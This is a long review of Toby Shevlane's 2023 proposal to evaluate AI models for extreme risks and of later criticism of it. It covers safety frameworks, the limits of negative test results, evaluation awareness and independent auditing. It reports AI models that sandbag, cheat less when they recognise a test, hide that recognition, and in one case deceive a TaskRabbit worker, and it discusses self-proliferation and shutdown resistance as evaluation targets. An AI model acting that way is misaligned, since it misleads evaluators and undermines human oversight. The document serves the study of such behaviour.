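# Reception and criticism of Toby Shevlane's evaluation-centred approach to extreme AI risk

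## What the 2023 paper proposed and how it was first received

Model evaluation is the empirical testing of an AI model's properties. By 2023, developers were already testing their models for bias, toxic language and false statements. In May of that year, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers should also test whether models were able and inclined to do harm on a very large scale. They wrote that the results should guide decisions about whether to train a model, whether to release it, what to tell outsiders about it and how tightly to secure it.

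Toby Shevlane, the lead author, was then a researcher at Google DeepMind and now works at the forecasting company Mantic. The paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, at its competitors OpenAI and Anthropic, at universities in Britain and Canada, and at non-profits such as the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Alignment Research Center. This range of employers impressed several early readers more than anything in the text did.

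### Extreme risks and two kinds of test

Shevlane and colleagues used "extreme risk" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states. At the time, the European Union was drafting its AI Act, which sorted AI systems largely by use and listed certain applications as high-risk. They thought this left a gap because a sufficiently dangerous model could do great harm even in a seemingly harmless application, so someone had to examine the model as well as its use.

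"Model evaluation for extreme risks" left two kinds of harm out of scope. The first depends mostly on how AI interacts with wider social and economic forces, and testing a single model reveals little about it. The second comes from models that do important jobs badly, which existing accuracy tests can already detect.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to extreme harm. The paper describes nine such capabilities, among them:

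- **Cyber-offence:** finding flaws in software or hardware, writing code to exploit them, and evading detection once inside a network.
- **Weapons acquisition:** getting hold of existing weapons or helping to build new ones, for instance by giving usable instructions for a bioweapon.
- **Situational awareness:** telling apart training, testing and real use, which would let a model behave differently in each.
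- **Self-proliferation:** escaping from the computers it runs on, earning money, and renting computing power to operate other AI systems.

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model is inclined to use its capabilities harmfully. Evaluators would look for signs that it pursues long-term goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down, or can be drawn into colluding with other AI systems against human interests. Shevlane and his co-authors expected this to be the harder kind of test to build. A chatbot may say it has no objection to being switched off, but that is weak evidence of what it would do with a real chance to prevent it. They proposed testing models across many settings, including staged temptations known as honeypots, and studying their internal workings as well as their behaviour.

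The paper connects the two kinds of test with one rule, which is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. A model that could guide a small group through making a pathogen falls under this rule even if it refuses every request to do so, because developers are to assume that the refusals fail. The model doesn't need every necessary skill itself, since a user, a hired worker or another AI system might supply what is missing. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment evaluations, that it will behave as intended. Shevlane called this "an unusually high standard of safety" in a Google DeepMind post, *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (2023).

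The rule is cautious about intentions. It has no similar caution about capabilities, and a dangerous skill that the tests miss never triggers it.

### One model's path through the workflow

In a hypothetical example that follows the paper's steps, a company plans to train Heron, a model larger than any it has built.

Heron does not exist yet, so the company tests its predecessor and small experimental models and extrapolates from the results. If each larger model in the series finds more exploitable software flaws, and the trend suggests Heron could carry out serious cyberattacks, the company records this in a training risk assessment. Shevlane and colleagues held that a sufficiently concerning result should delay the training run. The company could use the delay to work out why the skill emerged, or to change the data, architecture or training tasks. It could also train a smaller model instead.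 It should not merely adjust the training until the scores look better.

If training starts, the company repeats the tests at regular intervals, and a bad enough result should pause the run. In "mature governance regimes", going ahead with a risky run could require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. The practical advice in a footnote is to have other useful work ready for computers left idle by a pause, and to avoid promising customers or investors a firm release date.

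Once Heron is trained, the company's own staff, outside researchers and independent auditors all test it. Regulation or industry standards could set a minimum length for this stage. The findings inform a deployment risk assessment of whether Heron is safe to release at all and, if so, with what guardrails. The recommendation may be against release, or for a narrower release with, for example, fewer users or no ability to browse the web and run code. Shevlane and his co-authors warned that a sufficiently capable and badly aligned model could pose an extreme risk even in a restricted release. They added that use inside the company could need the same checks, since a coding assistant might insert subtle vulnerabilities into the company's own software.

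The company releases Heron gradually, widening access as evidence of safety accumulates. Users will find uses that no tester thought of, so the company monitors what happens, collects incident reports and designs new tests for anything unexpected. Heron needs fresh evaluation if new tools or further training could raise the risk. The company can restrict or withdraw Heron at any point, and if the release was recognisably unsafe in hindsight, an external audit could examine how the company came to approve it.

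The company also has a duty to report noteworthy results to other developers, regulators or researchers, and to secure the model against thieves, its own staff and the model itself, using isolated machines and a way to cut off access quickly.

The workflow has many points at which a bad result could stop Heron, but the paper does not specify how well Heron would have to do, or on which test, for the result to be "sufficiently concerning". Without a regulator, the company that wants to release Heron makes that judgement.

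### What the authors conceded and what they asked for

The authors were open about weaknesses. They announced "at least five limitations" and then listed six:

1. Risk depends on factors outside the model, such as tools that other companies release later or how well society withstands an attack.
2. Nobody can anticipate every path to extreme harm, least of all with a highly capable model that may find paths of its own.
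3. Some properties are hard to uncover. GPT-3 had been in existence for many months before researchers showed that asking a model to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. A model that recognises a test might also behave well only for the duration.
4. Some capabilities emerge only at larger scale, which makes forecasts from small models unreliable.
5. The supply of outside evaluators and auditors was under-developed.
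6. People may trust the results too much and release risky models under a false sense of security.

Shevlane and his co-authors concluded that model evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, and that developers must combine it with other ways of assessing risk and a wider commitment to safety.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" also described ways evaluation could itself cause harm. Published results or test materials could help someone build a dangerous model. News of a rival's progress could push a laboratory to take less care. Developers might train models to pass the tests, much as Volkswagen engineered cars to pass emissions tests, and the tests would then no longer indicate risk. Testing can also affect people outside the laboratory. During the evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on the odd-jobs site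 TaskRabbit.

Developers, in the authors' view, should pay for research on evaluations, write internal policies for responding to the results, give outsiders access to their models and help educate policymakers. For policymakers they had four suggestions:

- track dangerous capabilities and progress in alignment, perhaps through a formal reporting process;
- invest in the ecosystem of external evaluators;
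- mandate external audits of highly capable general-purpose models and of developers' risk assessments;
- write extreme-risk evaluations into the regulation of deployment, making clear that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed.

The last two would require binding regulation, meaning legal duties backed by penalties, so the paper is not a case for leaving developers to police themselves. But its language is tentative, and it presents these measures as things policymakers "could" do.

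### First reactions

The day after publication, the business magazine *Fortune* ran an interview with Shevlane in its AI newsletter. Shevlane said that any standard for deciding whether a system is safe to release needs tools for finding out what the system can do and where it goes wrong. Shevlane also defended testing by outsiders because it provides accountability and checks developers' safety claims.

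In *Top A.I. companies are getting serious about A.I. safety*, the reporter Kahn (2023) thought the ideas might become the basis of an industry-wide effort and guide regulators. But Kahn found the specifics less interesting than the agreement between rival laboratories, at a time when competition was making them more secretive. Kahn doubted that such cooperation would last without a government-sponsored process, and noted that antitrust law might hinder it. Kahn wrote that the most sensible course might be to stop building more powerful systems until people understand how to control them, as protesters outside the laboratories were demanding. Failing that, Kahn thought a shared framework was better than none. Kahn inaccurately summarised the paper as suggesting that internal processes might be enough to govern training, whereas it leaves room for an auditor or regulator to approve risky runs.

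People who worry about AI catastrophe debated the paper in more detail. The writer who introduced it on one of their online forums called it the first great public account of how evaluations could help avert an existential catastrophe. The writer thought that if humanity avoids one, good evaluations that everyone uses will probably be a large part of the reason.

A long comment underneath took the opposite view. The commenter argued that the approach amounted to building things that might be extremely dangerous and then checking how bad they were. In the commenter's view, the paper acknowledges its weaknesses near the end but ignores them everywhere else, even though they make the scheme mostly useless in practice. Above all, the commenter doubted the companies, arguing that an organisation that has spent a fortune on a capable model will not shelve it, and that evaluation will mainly help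 the organisation persuade itself that it has done enough. The commenter added that even if the leading laboratories behaved perfectly, others would build the same capabilities without any safety framework.

The charge that the paper ignores its own caveats is only partly fair. Shevlane and colleagues included monitoring after release in their workflow because, they wrote, nobody can fully foresee a model's behaviour before release, and they refer the reader to the limitations there. Their criteria for a good evaluation also include robustness to deception. But they never worked out how much less a developer should trust a reassuring result given all the limitations they listed, and the commenter's criticism is fair on that point.

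One respondent defended the companies' record, noting that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back to improve its alignment and that Anthropic had delayed its model Claude to avoid speeding up the race. This defence relied partly on private conversations with employees, which readers could not check. The respondent also described how the Alignment Research Center's evaluators left a safety margin by giving models extra tools and training before testing them. The critic granted that the delays were real but doubted that such restraint would survive years of growing commercial pressure.

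The two also disagreed about what the paper allows. The defender understood that no user would get access to a model that evaluators found dangerous. The critic pointed out that the rule about highly dangerous models includes conditions for deploying one, and the text supports the critic. The paper does tell policymakers that models posing extreme risks should not be deployed, but a highly dangerous model with strong enough safeguards would presumably no longer count as posing such a risk. Whether it could be deployed would then depend on who judges the safeguards.

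Other participants looked for a middle position. One argued that the critic was too sceptical, since strong capability tests during training, enforced by governments, would be nearly enough to prevent dangerous training runs. That may well be true, but the paper only hints at such a regime. Another thought even a flawed plan was useful to have in public, where people could see its flaws, but worried that it might turn into safety theatre.

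One reader made the narrower complaint that the paper tells developers to *delay* a planned run or *pause* a current one, but not to *cancel* it. The reader argued that if tests predict a system much smarter than humans and nobody knows how to align one, waiting a few weeks changes nothing. Someone answered that "pause" naturally means stopping until it is safe to continue. The reader accepted that this was a possible reading, and that the advice to train a smaller model came close to what was needed, but still felt that the wording implied a short wait before returning to the original plan. The paper's footnote about idle computers and release dates somewhat supports that impression, because it treats an interrupted run as a scheduling problem.

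### From the paper to Google DeepMind's safety framework

A year later, Google DeepMind adopted a safety framework, which is a developer's published policy stating which test results trigger which safeguards. It supplied some of what the 2023 paper had left open. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented the policy on 17 May 2024. The framework clearly resembles the 2023 paper, whose last-named author was Allan Dafoe, but the announcement also credits other DeepMind research and responsible capability scaling, an approach already spreading through the industry.

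The framework is built on Critical Capability Levels. For each kind of severe harm, researchers trace the ways a model could contribute to it and work out the minimum capability the model would need. "Early warning evaluations" should then detect when a model is approaching that level, before it reaches it, triggering a plan to secure the model and prevent misuse. The first version covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research.

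Albergotti (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* that DeepMind planned to re-test its models whenever the computing power used in training had grown six-fold, or after three months of fine-tuning. Albergotti welcomed the effort but thought it lacked detail on how the tests would work, and was not sure that the technology existed to make it succeed.

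*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of similar policies, lists twelve developers that have published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The 2023 paper had called for internal policies of this kind, but it is hard to tell how many of the twelve it directly influenced.

Google's framework has been through four editions. The latest, version 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026, and Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+*, found that it was still the newest in late September. It sets critical levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration or automation of AI research. Below some of these, it adds "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm. One tracked level applies when a model has enough situational awareness and stealth that Google cannot rule out the model significantly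 undermining human control. Before general release, a model that reaches a critical level needs a safety case, which is a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is stricter than the 2023 paper in some respects, because it names thresholds, but looser in others. The paper's first line of defence was to avoid training a dangerous model. Under the framework, Google can keep developing a model that has crossed a threshold as long as its security is adequate, and safeguards against misuse or misalignment become a condition only at deployment. When deciding whether the risk of misuse is acceptable, Google may also consider whether another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections, which the paper did not allow for. The paper also called for mandatory audits, whereas the framework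 involves outside experts "where required or appropriate". A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the new edition an improvement overall but called its governance section thin and its external accountability limited.

The people behind the policy have also been moving within Google. In August 2026, DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* that a responsibility team of about 90 was leaving DeepMind for the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy, and that some inside the company feared for the team's independence.

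On 30 September 2026 Google announced that it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This looks much like the staged release that Shevlane and his co-authors had sketched. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which followed in October, assesses the model against the framework's levels, covers testing by independent testers, and examines whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed on them. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though the model was automating some parts of the work.

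## Whether testing can show that a capability is absent

Google found that Gemini 4 Argon did not significantly accelerate AI research from end to end. Companies rely on negative results like this one whenever they release a model with ordinary safeguards, because stricter safeguards apply only to models that reach a threshold. The 2023 paper did not settle how much weight a negative result deserves.

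Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a negative result is worth little. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. They criticised AI companies' safety cases, naming the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They did not discuss the 2023 paper, but their argument also applies to it because its workflow depends on negative results at every stage.

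### Why a failure is weaker evidence than a success

Barnett and Thiergart reject two premises that they say safety cases often rely on. The first is that a model which does not show a capability in testing probably cannot cause harm with it. The second is that milder warning signs will appear before the dangerous capability does.

If a model finds a security flaw or manipulates someone in a controlled setting, that success sets a lower bound on what the model can do. However, a model that had memorised the answers to a test would pass without having the skill. A score of 60% on a standard set of cybersecurity questions predicts the score on similar questions, but it may not predict how well the model would carry out a real attack.

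A model's failure on a test is harder to interpret than a success. The model may lack the capability, but the evaluators may also have used poor prompts or tools to elicit it. The task may not have resembled the real activity closely enough. The evaluators may have tested the wrong thing because they didn't think of the most important way the model could cause harm. Or the model may have recognised the test and underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

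Evaluators can rule out bad elicitation only if they know they have found the best way of using the model, and they have no method for establishing that. Further training or better tools could always turn a failure into a success. A model might also pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests cannot establish an upper bound, meaning the most a model could do under any conditions.

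Their main example is dated, but it shows how far a test can underestimate what a model can do. CyberSecEval 2, a 2024 test, included buffer overflows, flaws in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. Google researchers then gave the same model better tools in a project called Naptime, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with repeated attempts.

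A test that does not find a capability cannot prove that the capability is absent. Barnett and Thiergart go further and say that such a result is not even strong evidence of absence. Whether they are right depends on how likely the evaluators were to find the capability if it was there. Nobody seriously thinks that GPT-2, a 2019 model that struggled to keep a story coherent for a page, could run a cyberattack with better prompting, although no test has proved that it couldn't. The concern applies to models near a threshold, which are the ones that companies need the tests for.

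### What a hundred failures would show

Some of the uncertainty is statistical. If a model with a true success rate of *p* makes 100 independent attempts at a task, the chance that it fails every time is (1 − *p*)^100, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.03. After 100 failures, evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below roughly 3%.

If a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, evaluators who make 100 attempts have about a 37% chance of seeing no successes, since 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37. But someone who made 1,000 attempts with the same model would almost certainly succeed at least once, because the chance of failing every time is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

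The table shows how many failures it would take to rule this out. The figures in the last column hold if the true success rate equals the upper limit.

| Trials, all failures | 95% upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% |

Evaluators therefore need to make far more attempts than the attacker will. This matters most in hacking, where software can make thousands of attempts with little effort and successes are obvious. In biology an attempt may take weeks of laboratory work, so a low success rate is more reassuring.

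Even the 3% limit holds only for tasks like those in the test, attempted with the same prompts and tools. More trials with the original CyberSecEval 2 set-up would have measured GPT-4 Turbo's 5% score more precisely, but would not have moved the estimate closer to 71%.

### Warning signs that may not come

The second premise matters because companies want to act before a dangerous model exists. The forecasts in the 2023 workflow and Google DeepMind's early warning evaluations both depend on warning signs appearing early enough for someone to notice and respond before the danger arises.

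Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways that relying on warning signs could fail. The time between the warning sign and the dangerous capability may be shorter than the interval between tests, so that a model passes one evaluation and is already dangerous by the next. Or the two may appear together, perhaps because a single improvement produces both. A better elicitation method could produce both without any new training.

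They present these as possibilities and give no case of a dangerous capability that appeared without warning. The argument therefore shows that companies cannot count on a warning, but not that a warning is unlikely. If the risk is misuse, a company that missed the signs could still test the finished model and decide not to release it. If the model is misaligned, that test may come too late, because training it and using it inside the company could already be dangerous.

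### Replies, and where they fail

A company worried about misuse only needs to know what an attacker could get its model to do. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. If evaluators are better than any plausible attacker at drawing out dangerous skills and still fail, the attacker will probably fail too. Evaluators can have advantages, such as access to a version of the model without safety training or the chance to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples).

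Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that outside evaluators mainly tested models that developers had already trained to refuse dangerous requests. A model may be capable of doing what it refuses to do. Bowen and colleagues wanted companies to report test results from before and after adding such safeguards, but conceded that even good results on both give only a lower bound on the risk.

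The reply fails once attackers can match the evaluators. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a thief copies them, attackers can fine-tune the model too. State-backed hackers may be better than the evaluators, and outsiders can't easily check because governments keep those abilities secret. Attackers can also use techniques invented after the test. The comparison with attackers doesn't cover a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use skills that no human has managed to bring out.

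Another option is to treat every score as a lower bound and leave a safety margin. Barnett and Thiergart recommend a version of this, in which a company stops development at conservative red lines until it has a better argument for safety. This seems the most practical response, but someone has to choose the margin. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose fourteen-fold between the first test and a single attempt with better tools, and nobody could have predicted that from the first test. Multiplying the score by a fixed factor also gives no margin when the score is zero. A margin wide enough for every surprise would probably stop many harmless models too, which would add to the commercial pressure to explain away bad results.

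Loose terminology makes such margins easy to forget. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in the introduction to *Safety by Measurement*, a review of evaluation methods, that tests can confirm a capability but can never definitively prove its absence. Yet they also write there that dangerous capability evaluations "establish upper bounds" on what models can do. Such tests give the best result that the evaluators managed to get, which may be close to the maximum, but someone else may get a better one.

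Fine-tuning might also counter sandbagging. Grey and Segerie note that researchers have made language models underperform on tests for dangerous capabilities while keeping their scores on general ones. Training such a model on correct answers may reveal the hidden skill. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known software vulnerabilities, where humans can supply the answers, but not for a type of vulnerability that no human has discovered. They may overstate the difficulty a little, because evaluators can also reward a model automatically whenever its attack works, without showing it how. But automatic rewards do not fully solve the problem, because a model that never seriously tries will not earn them.

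### A trial with 153 novices

Most tests for biological risk consist of questions put to a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead measured whether AI helped people do laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025, without their usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together represent the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

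The main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Taken at face value, this result is reassuring, and it is better evidence than a model's score on a biology test.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the individual steps.

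The figure of 2.62 is loosely an upper limit, but only on the average benefit to novices with four hours of AI training, using models that are now several generations old, in a laboratory that someone else had equipped. Elicitation was also a problem, as two in five of those with AI never uploaded an image for the model to analyse, and participants struggled to get correct DNA sequences out of the models. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have helped. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

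### Anthropic's judgement of Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at the higher threshold, CB-2, could substitute for the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

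Three weeks later, Anthropic reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5, partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. The model's *System Card* (2026) reports that the two differed only modestly and that Opus 5.5 had not overcome several weaknesses Anthropic considered disqualifying. This argument is better than one based on a low score alone because it gives a reason why the model would fall short, but it still assumes that nobody will find a way around those weaknesses.

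In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the evidence from an exercise in which teams of people worked with the model on research problems. Most participants thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were.

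The teams also had significant practical problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the software and tools around the model. Better software might have produced better reports, which is a reason to suspect weak elicitation.

Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict and thought it unlikely that such an incremental improvement had crossed the threshold. But Mowshowitz wanted to know what score would have crossed it, and doubted that the method would detect a sudden jump in advance, because someone will eventually work out how to overcome the ways these models fail. The first complaint seems easier to fix, since Anthropic could state beforehand what result would change its verdict, even if it can't rule out a capability that the exercise missed.

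Outside evaluators also word such conclusions carefully. METR (2026), a non-profit that tested Mythos 5.2 before release, was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. Reporting a negative result this way is more honest than saying "the model cannot", but a regulator who has to make a yes-or-no decision may find it harder to use.

### Models that recognise a test

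Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, or might be. It makes a negative result harder to trust, because a model that behaves differently during tests may fail at a task it could do, or avoid misconduct it would otherwise commit.

In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, investigators used tools for reading the model's internal states to check whether it treated the situation as a test in a way that affected its behaviour. They found a strong sign of this in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum contributor cheema (2026) objected that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without one, readers cannot tell whether the audits made the model look safer than it is, or by how much.

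A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model with stricter safeguards (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 took a shortcut 34% of the time on a task that tempted it to cheat, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task for this comparison, and peralice called the findings very tentative.

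The experiment concerns what a model is inclined to do, so it bears more on alignment evaluations than on tests of capability. A model that holds back from cheating has not necessarily hidden a skill. But a model that recognises a test could also sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and outside observers may find it hard to tell that the model has recognised the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes British government testing in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

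In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that capabilities may change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks.

### Whether safety is a property of the model

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raised a separate objection, which would apply even if tests were perfect. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. They criticised the whole practice of looking for safety in the model, including companies' attempts to train models to refuse harmful requests.

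Narayanan and Kapoor gave the example of a phishing email, which may only mention a deadline and ask the reader to open a link. The harm comes from the linked page, which is not part of the model's input. A model could avoid writing such emails only by refusing to write emails at all. They concluded that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, as email scanners are. They made a similar point about bioweapons, where the hard part is obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work, and criticised an OpenAI study for testing only the search for information. The trial by Hong and colleagues partly fills that gap, although it supplied the materials and so did not test whether people could obtain them.

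This criticism applies less to the 2023 paper than the essay's title suggests. Shevlane and his co-authors had conceded that risk depends on factors outside the model, and they asked mainly what a model could contribute to extreme harm. Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to ask a similar question. They thought red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, should give early warning of what new models make possible, so that society can prepare. They disagree with the 2023 paper more about how to respond to a bad result. Shevlane and his co-authors would hold the model back, while Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly strengthen the defences around it.

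In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This is right, though Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed for exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, and said that testing and aligning models was not useless. Their case is strongest for phishing, where email scanners already exist, and weaker where no good outside defence is ready. They also said their essay was mainly about misuse, so it offers less guidance on a model that causes harm on its own.

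## Developers testing themselves and independent auditing

When Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, it was judging its own product by a standard it had set. A negative result leaves room for interpretation, and a company that wants to release a model has an obvious reason to interpret it generously. The 2023 paper recommended that outsiders test models as well. Much of the later argument is about how independent those outsiders are.

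### Insiders, researchers and auditors

Shevlane and colleagues described three sources of evaluation. The developer's staff test the model. Outside researchers test it too, usually through an API, which lets them send requests to the model without holding a copy of it. External auditors assess the model to help judge whether the developer can safely release it or train a new one.

They wrote that there is "no substitute" for internal testing, because the developer's researchers know the model's design and have deeper access to it than an API allows. They also suggested that developers set up a safety evaluation team that is separate from the people who build the models and reports directly to the company's leaders.

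Shevlane and his co-authors argued that outside auditors cannot replace developers' own testing, but they did not think that testing was enough. They wanted a range of auditors covering different risks, and suggested making audits mandatory. The obstacle in 2023 was a shortage of auditors, because the auditing ecosystem was under-developed, and they left open what would make an auditor independent. Their position is easy to mistake for a defence of self-assessment, as Kahn more or less did in *Fortune*.

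### What independence consists of

California's governor commissioned a group of academics to advise the state on AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), sorts evaluators by their relation to the developer. The first party is the developer, a second party is a contractor working for it, and a third party is an outsider, ideally with no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. Thousands of people are willing to test models as third parties, far more than any company employs to do so. Their wider range of backgrounds also helps them notice what the developer's staff overlook.

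The labels hide a good deal, though. An evaluator may take no money from a company and still see only what the company chooses to show. Independence depends on the answers to at least five questions:

- Who pays the evaluator?
- Who decides whether the evaluator gets access?
- What may the evaluator see?
- Who controls what the evaluator publishes?
- Who has to act on the findings?

The most familiar worry is that developers pay their outside evaluators. Bommasani and colleagues want the public to know whether a developer pays an evaluator and whether it limits what the evaluator may disclose. They mention Epoch AI's testing of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and Epoch did not make this public until OpenAI announced o3's score. The score may have been sound, but readers needed to know about the funding to judge it.

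A company can also restrict evaluators who fund their own work and use only its public products. Terms of service often forbid safety research, so researchers who expose a flaw risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. The rest usually worked under contracts whose terms were not public. Their evaluations tended to be one-off, and companies often updated their systems without inviting evaluators back.

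### What an audit adds to a model test

Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean more than a model test. Their auditors would verify a company's safety and security claims and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would need secure access to private company information, such as training processes, records of decisions and interviews with staff.

Suppose the company that built Heron, the hypothetical model from the 2023 workflow, reports that Heron failed a set of hacking tasks. An outside tester could repeat the tasks and confirm the failure. An auditor could also check whether the tested version was the one the company meant to release, and how hard staff had tried to elicit the skill. The auditor might learn from interviews that managers had rushed the safety team, or that engineers were already using Heron inside the company.

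This would not establish an upper bound on what Heron can do. But a failure after three months of serious elicitation is much better evidence of inability than a failure after an afternoon, and outsiders who read only the score cannot tell how much elicitation was done.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice, and they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. At the next level, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors would see more private information and rely less on the company's word. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet audit at the top two levels, so even a good audit today depends partly on the company telling the truth.

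The proposal draws on the experience of other industries, including their failures. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX showed the danger of letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. Enron and Wirecard both collapsed despite having outside auditors, and Brundage and colleagues use such cases to warn about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. That warning seems especially relevant to AI, because auditors in the field would have only a few large potential clients.

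### What companies have promised

Companies' safety frameworks show how much outside scrutiny the companies have committed to in writing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve of these frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion if it did not mention the practice and 100% if it met the highest standard. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

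The table gives the marks for three of the criteria that concern outsiders: whether third parties vet the methods for testing capabilities, whether third parties repeat those tests, and whether the company involves external auditors.

| Company | Vetting of test methods | Repeating of tests | External auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% | 50% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 90% |
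| Meta | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Amazon | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| xAI | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 25% |

G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and Magic, a small American developer of coding models, scored highest for vetting, but neither scored above 25%. Google DeepMind, Shevlane's employer when the 2023 paper called for mandatory audits, scored 10% on all three criteria. All twelve companies scored 0% on another criterion, a commitment to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

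Anthropic's 75% for external auditors is a high score for a limited commitment, a roughly annual review of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had followed its process without checking whether the process had kept anyone safe. G42's 90% also calls for some caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose.

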